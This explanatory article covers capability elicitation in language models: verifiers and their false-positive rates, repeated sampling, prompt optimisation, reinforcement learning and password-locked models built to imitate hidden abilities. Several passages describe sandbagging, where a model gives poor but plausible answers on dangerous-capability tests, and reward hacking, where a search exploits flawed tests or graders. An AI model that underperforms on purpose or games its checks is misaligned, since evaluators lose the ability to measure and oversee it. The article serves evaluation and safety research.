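# Optimising against a verifier to find hidden capabilities in language models

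## Hidden capabilities and what it means to optimise against a verifier

A language model continues the text it is given, so it may fail a task under one prompt and complete it under another. Capability elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it already has. If a program can check the model's answers, the results can guide the procedure automatically. Developers and outside evaluators use these procedures to estimate how useful or dangerous a model is before deciding what to do with it.

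A problem from the programming-contest site AtCoder gives a small example of a hidden capability. The task is to read a string of N digits, interpret every substring as a decimal number, and print the sum of them all. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, gave it to Codestral-22B, a code-writing model. The original statement put the goal in summation notation and the limits in raw LaTeX markup, and Codestral's program passed neither of the two tests. The researchers then had another model reword the statement following a short set of rules. It replaced the symbols for the limits with "N is at least 1 and at most 200000" and put a plain sentence before the formula, asking for the sum over all valid pairs. The rewording added no information, but Codestral's next program passed every test. Three rounds of rewriting the statement in response to the error message had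 not helped.

Extra detail in a prompt can also make a model fail. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the shortest tour of a road network, for which a model's program printed 14 instead of 11. The program subtracted the longest single road from twice the total length, but the correct formula subtracts the longest path. After the researchers deleted one line, which gave the permitted range of road lengths, the model wrote the correct algorithm. They argue that the large upper limit, together with a note about overflow, had primed the model to use a memorised shortcut. They inferred this from the two programs and did not test the mechanism separately.

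On LiveCodeBench, the set of contest problems both cases come from, vaguer wording repaired about as many solutions as it broke (the ratio averaged 0.99 across ten models), so neither case means that plainer or shorter prompts are better in general. One repaired program proves that the model can produce a correct answer to that problem, but it is much weaker evidence about problems of the same kind.

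### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. If such a prompt exists but a developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from that party. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but known to a user who happened to find the right prompt.

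The word "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. By that standard, the plain-English version of the AtCoder problem is reasonable, but a prompt with the algorithm written out would not be. The definition is openly informal and does not settle intermediate cases, such as a hint that each digit contributes to the total separately. Evaluators have to settle these cases before starting an automatic search, because the search keeps whichever prompt scores best, even if that prompt gives the answer away.

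The definition also leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little further training would. Someone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could still bring out and exploit these abilities. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one before this training, so when training improves performance, people can still dispute whether the ability is new or was already there.

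### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

A model has a capability if at least one reasonable prompt works. Let s(p) be the model's true score on a task under prompt p. The model's ability is the largest value of s(p) over all reasonable prompts. A tester can only find the largest value among the prompts they try, which may be lower than the model's ability but never higher. A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability, provided that the scoring is sound and there are enough problems, while a low score may mean that nobody has found a better prompt.

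*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the testers elicited them is only a claim about how the model performed in a particular test setup.

Wording is only one source of the gap. A model may refuse a task that it could do, or a filter may discard its answer before it reaches the user. Either way, the score is zero. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns developers that tuning a refusal counter or a filter can improve a safety score without reducing the underlying capability. It also recommends that benchmark designers report explicit refusals separately from answers that silently fail to arrive.

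Giving a model tools can raise or lower its performance. *Frontier Lag* reports an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model work in several steps) often succeed with a better set-up. But *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which merely having a tool available lowered performance on questions that didn't need one.

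In some cases, the model can find a correct solution but rarely does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success on each problem, ranging from practically impossible to reliable, with an unstable region in between. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss the ability, but a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one success.

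The most worrying cause is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on purpose or because someone trained it to. Roger and Greenblatt, in a separate account of their experiments, describe how a model might give a poor but plausible answer to a prompt that is recognisably part of a test for dangerous capabilities, with no refusal to alert the tester. Models can also underperform for some users without any such intent. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

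These causes need different remedies. More attempts help when the solution path is rare, but not when a filter discards every answer. Better wording may remove a misleading cue without removing a lock trained into the model.

### The verifier and the loop

Looking for a better prompt by hand is slow and depends on the tester's imagination. Testers can automate the search with a verifier, which is a procedure that scores a model's answer. It can be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) or a second model that grades. In the coding experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, a program scored 1 if it produced the reference output within half a second without writing to any file, and 0 otherwise. Such a check does not specify how to solve the problem. The method depends on people often being able to recognise a good answer that they could not write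 themselves.

The verifier scores a *rollout*, which is one complete attempt by the model at a task, including any tool use along the way. The search then runs in a loop:

1. The model generates rollouts under the current prompt and weights.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The procedure selects better prompts or updates the model's weights, according to the scores.
4. The new prompt or the new model generates the next batch.

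Because every batch comes from the current state of the search, this is *online* optimisation.

The rules that rescued the AtCoder problem came from such a loop, with Codestral's weights frozen throughout. Akli and colleagues began with six handwritten rewriting rules. A language model proposed edits based on a record of which problems the rules had repaired, broken or left unsolved. The researchers kept an edited set of rules only if it solved at least one more of 40 fresh problems than the set it came from. After ten generations, they chose the final set using 100 problems kept out of the search and tested it on 300 others.

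When the loop changes the weights, it is a form of *reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains a model to make its higher-scoring rollouts more likely. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked answers from a person or another model. Plain SFT needs no verifier during training, but someone has to supply good answers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that a model would do better by following inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations.

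One can also use a verifier just once, to filter a fixed set of answers, and then fine-tune a model on those that remain. This resembles the loop, except that the answers don't change as the model trains. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the two approaches. In *expert iteration*, one of their RL methods, the current model writes one answer to each of 640 problems. The procedure keeps the 64 best, breaking ties at random, and trains the model on them. The updated model then writes the next 640. Their filtering baseline selects from the same number of answers in the same way, but all of these come from a separate, weak model that never improves.

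Suppose 2% of the first 640 answers are correct. The 64 selected answers would then include about 13 correct ones and 51 wrong ones picked at random. A model that imitated this mixture exactly would be right about 20% of the time, so its next 640 answers would include about 128 correct ones, more than enough to fill all 64 places. With filtering from a fixed source, the selected answers would stay at about 20% correct however often the procedure was repeated. Real training is less tidy, but this compounding is the reason to run a loop. If none of the first answers is correct, however, a pass-or-fail score gives the loop no basis for choosing among them.

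### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a search has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability that the experimenter can measure directly. For their coding task they took Deepseek-7B-Coder and fine-tuned it on two sorts of example. When the prompt contained a password, the target answer came from a strong model, a version of the same base model fine-tuned on solutions by GPT-4. Otherwise the target came from a version of the much smaller Pythia-1B. In their notation, slightly simplified, the training data are

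D_lock = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

where x is a problem, y an answer, pwd the password, and π_weak and π_strong are the two models that supply the answers. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", at both ends of the prompt. Of the weak examples, 80% carried a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to respond to the right phrase and not to any odd sentence.

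The result is a *password-locked model*. Its score without the password is the floor, and its score with the password is the ceiling. An experimenter can then apply an elicitation method that does not use the password and measure how far the score rises. If the floor is 10%, the ceiling 50% and the score after elicitation 40%, the method has recovered three quarters of the hidden performance. In the 2024 experiments, RL often recovered most of the hidden performance, and SFT on a handful of good demonstrations did so on most tasks.

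The ceiling covers only what the password brings out, so tools, or training that teaches something new, could take a model past it. Password-locked models may also be too easy a test. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may make it easier to elicit than an ability a model happens not to show. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which gives RL some partly successful answers to build on. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of emergent goals or their own reasoning.

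Password-locked models also vary in how well the lock resists prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on password-locked versions of the model Mistral. On the locked base model, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 57.8%, higher than any method that altered the weights. A lock that can be bypassed with a few examples is a poor stand-in for an ability that no tester can reach by prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models, which they had not hardened against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training).

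### Who runs such a search, and in what order

Developers need these estimates when they decide whether to train a model further or release it. If they underestimate a dangerous ability, they may release a model without the safeguards it needs. Outside evaluators need the estimates too, but sometimes they can only send prompts and read answers, so they can't use the half of the method that involves training. The estimates also matter for useful abilities. Roger and Greenblatt worry about models that underperform specifically at safety-critical work, such as pointing out errors in another model's output.

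The evaluator first chooses a verifier and measures how often it accepts wrong answers, because optimisation will expose its flaws. Repeated sampling and prompt search are the natural next step, since they leave the model unchanged and take less compute than training. RL follows if the evaluator has the access and the budget. If the score is still low, the evaluator has to consider whether the search could have found the ability at all. If the score has risen, the evaluator has to check whether the rise reflects the intended ability and whether the model had that ability before training. A comparison with SFT then shows whether optimising against the verifier achieved anything that training on demonstrations would not have.

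METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tells evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to do this work on a separate set of development tasks and to sort the failures they find there into spurious and real. Evaluators may patch spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes. They should try in good faith to reduce real failures on the development tasks, but any that remain in the final test must count as failures.

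## Choosing a verifier and measuring its errors

A verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. False positives can make a search appear to find an ability that the model lacks, while false negatives can hide one that it has. An evaluator can estimate both rates before the search begins. How low the rates need to be depends on how rarely the model succeeds.

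### What each kind of verifier checks

| Verifier | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | Possible partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether the final answer matches a key | The reasoning, including lucky guesses | Points for each part of a question |
| Unit tests | Whether a program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | Every other input | Share of tests passed |
| Captured flag or other end state | Whether the model obtained a secret or left a system in the required state | How the model got there | Milestones along the way |
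| Formal proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem | Lemmas proved |
| Rubric applied by a model | Whether the answer meets listed criteria, in the grader's judgement | Anything missing from the list | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Learned reward model | Whether the answer resembles answers with high ratings in its training data | Whether the answer is correct | A continuous score |

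Checkers that compare an answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one in an unfamiliar format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three common mathematics checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the right answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gave four checkers correct answers rewritten without changing their meaning. The most tolerant checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the least tolerant accepted 53.8%. For one library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another of the four allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, and it accepted off-by-one errors whenever the correct answer was larger.

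Unit tests can pass wrong programs if they cover too few cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that pass rates on the Python exercises in HumanEval fell by up to 28.9% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. The program that runs the tests can also be flawed. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty one that gave credit for printing the expected text, and it accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring each function to return the right value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

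In a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill, the model must retrieve a secret string from a target system. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, but a model that submits the right one may have copied it from a published solution instead of breaking in. Evaluators can block access to online solutions, as OpenAI did when it tested its open-weight gpt-oss model.

Even formal proof checking, which looks like the safest kind of verifier, can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. The kernel checks a proof only against the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, where, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks over five Lean benchmarks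 and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, counting repeats across versions, and 398 of these came with a mechanical proof of the fault. Some theorems were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything.

Language models can grade open-ended answers, but their accuracy varies widely. *RubricEval* (2026) collects 3,486 judgements of single criteria, and Gupta and Joshi report that 18 graders ranged from 56% to 85% balanced accuracy on its harder half, where chance is 50%. A good marking scheme helps graders a great deal. In the exam-grading experiment of *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small graders gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had the official rubric. Without it, scores rose and the graders disagreed.

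Model graders also tend to be lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the grader agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87% of 200 judgements, and its errors were mostly wrong answers that it accepted. The paper describes leniency as preferable to strictness for ranking models, but leniency is more dangerous in a search, because the search keeps whatever the grader accepts.

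Partial credit helps when no rollout succeeds, because the search can still rank attempts by the share of tests they pass. But a rollout can earn partial credit without showing the ability. If three of ten tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.3, which may be more than a serious attempt with a small bug. Similarly, a proof may earn credit for every lemma except the one that contains all the difficulty. It is safer to use partial credit to guide the search and to count only complete successes as evidence of the ability.

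### Why a rare ability needs a strict verifier

Suppose that a model is right 1% of the time, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the reward is earned. In general, if q is the share of answers that are right, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, then

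share of reward earned = q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α]

The rarer the ability, the more wrong answers the verifier can accept by mistake. The table sets β to zero. Its middle columns use a false-positive rate of 2%, and the last column gives the highest false-positive rate at which 90% of the reward would still be earned.

| Model is right | Right answers accepted, of 10,000 | Wrong answers accepted | Reward earned | Highest α for 90% earned |
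|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5,000 | 100 | 98% | 11% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% | 0.011% |

A 2% false-positive rate does little harm when the model is right half the time. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, only about 2% of the answers it accepts are wrong. With the same verifier and a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, about 95% of accepted answers are wrong, which makes the results unreliable.

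False negatives do less damage to this ratio. A verifier that rejected 40% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones would accept 60 answers in the 1% example, all of them right. Gupta and Joshi cite a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, on test sets with artificially corrupted answers. At those rates, it would accept 61 right answers and 198 wrong ones in the same example, so less than a quarter of the answers it rewarded would be right.

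There is an argument that this matters less than it appears to. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a channel that flips the true score R, which is 0 or 1, at fixed rates. The average score that the verifier gives is then

α + (1 − α − β)R

Every wrong answer receives a reward of α on average. RL methods that compare each answer with its group's average cancel this constant, leaving a signal only slightly weaker than the true one (0.98 times as strong in the 1% example).

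This argument holds only if the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to what the answer contains. If the 198 wrong answers share a feature, such as printing the expected text, the model can learn to produce that feature, which is initially twice as common as a right answer. Averaging also doesn't help a procedure that simply keeps accepted answers.

The verifier's errors also distort the measured ability. In the example, the model appears to succeed 2.98% of the time, but a model with no ability would appear to succeed 2% of the time. The evaluator can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula to (score − α)/(1 − α − β), but the result depends heavily on the estimate of α. If the evaluator put α at 3% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

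### Auditing the verifier before the run

Overall agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a verifier for this purpose. In the 1% example, a verifier that rejected everything would be correct on 99% of answers. The evaluator needs the false-negative and false-positive rates separately. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal question answering, reports 88.3% agreement between a model grader and human raters. Its breakdown per 1,000 answers shows that the grader rejected 108 of the 720 right answers, a false-negative rate of 15%, and accepted 9 of the 280 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

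The audit sample should include answers the evaluator has constructed. Xin's method produces them with little effort for exact-answer checkers. Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning (1/2 as 0.5, or the same expression with a full stop added) gives a correct answer in an unusual form, so any rejection is a false negative. Changing the meaning, for instance by adding one, gives a known wrong answer. Ray's planted errors for other verifiers include a response that mentions the right number but concludes with a different one, a program with the visible test answers written into it, and a tool call with the right fields but wrong values. For a model grader, the evaluator should add empty answers and stock phrases. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or generic openings, such as a promise to reason step by step, raised the average false-positive rate to 14.6% for GPT-4o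 and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

The rest of the sample should come from the model under test, and people who can't see the verifier's decisions should label it. A grader that works on human writing may not work on a model's. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini met a statistical standard for replacing a human marker on human-written solutions but failed it on model-written ones, although there were too few reviewers for the result to be conclusive. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers as the model producing them got stronger.

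Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a careful one, with 200 blinded cases and two annotators who agreed 96% of the time. The verifier accepted two of the 100 invalid cases and rejected two of the 100 valid ones. Two acceptances in 100 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.2% to 7% (an exact 95% interval). For a model that is right 1% of the time, the earned share of the reward could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 80%. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need to test about 3,000 wrong answers and find that the verifier accepted none.

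The evaluator can avoid reading 3,000 answers when the ability is rare, because the verifier then rejects most of the model's output and every false positive is among the answers it accepts. In the example, it accepts 298 answers out of 10,000. Reading only the accepted answers doesn't reveal false negatives. If the verifier wrongly rejected 40 of the 100 right answers, they would be among more than 9,700 rejections, and a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one on average. Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives by sending a random share of rejected answers to a second checker, which works well when right answers are common. For a rare ability, the planted correct answers are more informative.

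The audit should count crashes separately from rejections. In one of Ray's tests, a standard validator failed to parse any of 80 faulty tool calls, so it accepted none of them, which would look like a perfect result if crashes were counted as rejections.

A stricter verifier can also handle fewer formats. When Ray replaced one mathematics checker with a stricter one, the ten false positives in 60 wrong answers disappeared, but the share of cases that the checker could parse fell from 90% to 76%. Huang and colleagues sent answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a model grader. This raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. But accepting an answer when either checker accepts it can't produce fewer false positives than using the rules alone. For a rare ability, an evaluator may do better to require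 both checkers to accept.

### What the 2026 audits of coding benchmarks found

A verifier can have serious flaws even after long use and expert review. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

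In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI selected these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it. They are also concentrated among the problems that remain unsolved after a long search, where an evaluator who did not know about the flaws would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

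A model can pass the same tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Wrong code can also pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker found an incorrect change that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure measures how many tasks have a loophole, and the false-positive rate on ordinary attempts may be much lower.

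OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with software agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), while panels of five engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The two methods differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. The estimates count somewhat different faults, but even the lowest is far too high for an evaluator to assume that a solution is wrong because it failed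 a test.

### Splitting the tasks and holding back a second verifier

Even a good verifier gives inflated scores on the tasks used to guide the search. The evaluator should therefore divide the tasks into three groups before starting. The search optimises on the *training tasks*. The evaluator uses the *selection tasks* to decide which prompt or version of the model to keep and when to stop. After making those choices, the evaluator runs the *final tasks* once and reports that score.

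Selection needs its own group of tasks because the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 10%, the best score among them on 100 tasks will average about 16%. Related tasks should stay in the same group, because a model can reuse a specific solution from one bug on another in the same project, or from one hacking exercise on another with the same target.

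This split does not catch errors in the verifier, because a trick that gets wrong answers accepted on the training tasks will probably also work on the final ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that an evaluator cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers from what they can observe during this kind of training. The evaluator needs separate information about correctness. One source is a second verifier that is never used to compute the reward or decide when to stop. For example, Ray records a stricter checker's decisions during the search but does not use them to guide it.

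The second verifier should make different mistakes from the first. Another model grader may add little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading graders overlapped so much that the nine graders were worth about two independent votes. A shared rubric causes a similar problem. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but graders of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. For code, the second verifier could be hidden tests written by someone who has not seen the first set. For a captured flag, it could be a person who reads the command log to check how the model obtained the flag.

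The evaluator should also audit the second verifier, and save some of the budget to audit the first by hand again after the search. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, since training changes the answers the verifier has to judge.

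## Searching by repeated sampling and by changing the prompt

After auditing the verifier, an evaluator can begin searching without updating the model's weights. They can ask the same question many times, change the prompt, or ask the model to improve on earlier answers. The results also show whether RL would have any successes to reinforce.

### How many attempts a rare success needs

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, the probability of at least one correct answer is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

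| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex. The evaluator draws n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. Then

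pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, a random selection of 100 includes it 10% of the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 10%. The evaluator calculates this for each problem and then averages over problems.

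Replacing p with c/n in the simpler formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose p is 50%, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator estimates it from two answers. The evaluator will see zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. For these results, the simpler formula gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, with a weighted average of 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, with a weighted average of 75%.

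The best sampling settings also depend on k. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a more varied set of answers is more likely to include a correct one.

Repeated sampling can reveal capabilities that a single attempt misses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems with 10,000 attempts at each.

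With so many attempts, some correct final answers could be lucky guesses. To check this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to school mathematics problems, and found that more than 90% of it was sound. Fifteen of the answers came from problems the model solved at most 10% of the time. The reasoning was valid in 11 of these and invalid in one, while the other three answers matched a wrong answer key.

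### Why an average success rate misleads

Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In ten attempts, Codex would almost always solve the first, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time, for an average of 63%. If every problem instead had the average per-attempt success rate of about 36%, Codex would solve almost 99% of them in ten attempts. An evaluator who extrapolates from the average will overestimate what more sampling can achieve, because easy problems account for most of the average and hard ones for most of the remaining failures.

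Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Across the set, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power law, which is much slower, because a tail of problems with tiny success rates per attempt stays unsolved long after the model has solved the others.

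The evaluator should therefore keep the counts for each problem. A sample of n answers cannot distinguish a success rate well below 1/n from zero, but the number of problems with no successes is still useful. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates, including these problems, and used it to predict the results of further sampling. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages.

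### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection generates n answers, scores each one with the verifier and returns the highest-scoring answer. No other step is needed if the verifier is accurate and takes few resources to run. If the evaluator can check only a few answers, the model or another program has to choose which ones first.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, worked under such a limit. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Their procedure had five steps:

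1. The model wrote up to 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, and the researchers discarded those that did not compile.
2. The model wrote programs that generate test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The researchers kept inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. They ran every program on 100 of these inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs.
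4. The model compared representatives of the groups in pairs, with about ten comparisons for each group, and the number of wins decided the ranking.
5. The researchers submitted programs from the top groups in turn to the official grader, moving on when a subtask was solved.

With 50 programs per subtask, the model scored 332 points out of 600. With 5,000 it scored 447, enough for a gold medal, although this was a single run. Submitting randomly chosen programs from the same 5,000 scored 300, and ranking the groups by majority vote scored 314. The gain therefore depended on the ranking as well as the extra samples. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments models read and write), or about 37,000 per program, and the ranking took about the same number.

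### Optimising the prompt against a score

Sampling only helps if the prompt leaves the model some chance of success. Automated prompt optimisation searches for a prompt that improves that chance. One such method, GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), also uses the verifier's text output, such as compiler errors or the criteria that an answer failed.

GEPA begins with a simple prompt and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and one for selection. In each round it runs an existing prompt on a few feedback tasks. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and the error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool of existing prompts. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

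The choice of which prompt to rewrite makes a large difference. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one selection task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task. When choosing which of these to rewrite, it favours those that are best on many tasks. This preserves a prompt that solves one unusual problem even if its average score is poor. Across four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, the method improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when always rewriting the prompt with the best average.

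Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, an RL method that rewards answers for scoring above their group's average. Each GRPO run used 24,000 rollouts, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Qwen3 8B | Starting prompt | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 |

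Training beat GEPA only on AIME. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback tasks to reach its best results. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut the number of full tests on the selection set from 30 to 20, and its variants still had the best results in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

The same search can find prompts that hide an ability. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into the instructions for AIME problems. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, although the prompt still described the task correctly. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

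A higher score after prompt optimisation may come partly from better formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to output only the boxed answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. As a result, the verifier accepted some answers that it would previously have rejected for their form.

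The evaluator should also read the winning prompt, because it may contain answers. One of GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA gives general advice on searching for missing documents but also includes a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago, apparently taken from a training question. The score on the final tasks shows whether such a prompt helps with new questions. The search doesn't always find an improvement. In a tight-budget comparison in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged.

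### Evolutionary and tree search

Best-of-n discards everything in a failed attempt, even if part of it was useful. Evolutionary search gives the better attempts back to the model, which tries to improve them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the higher-scoring ones, an evaluator program runs and scores the results, and the best of these become the starting points for the next generation.

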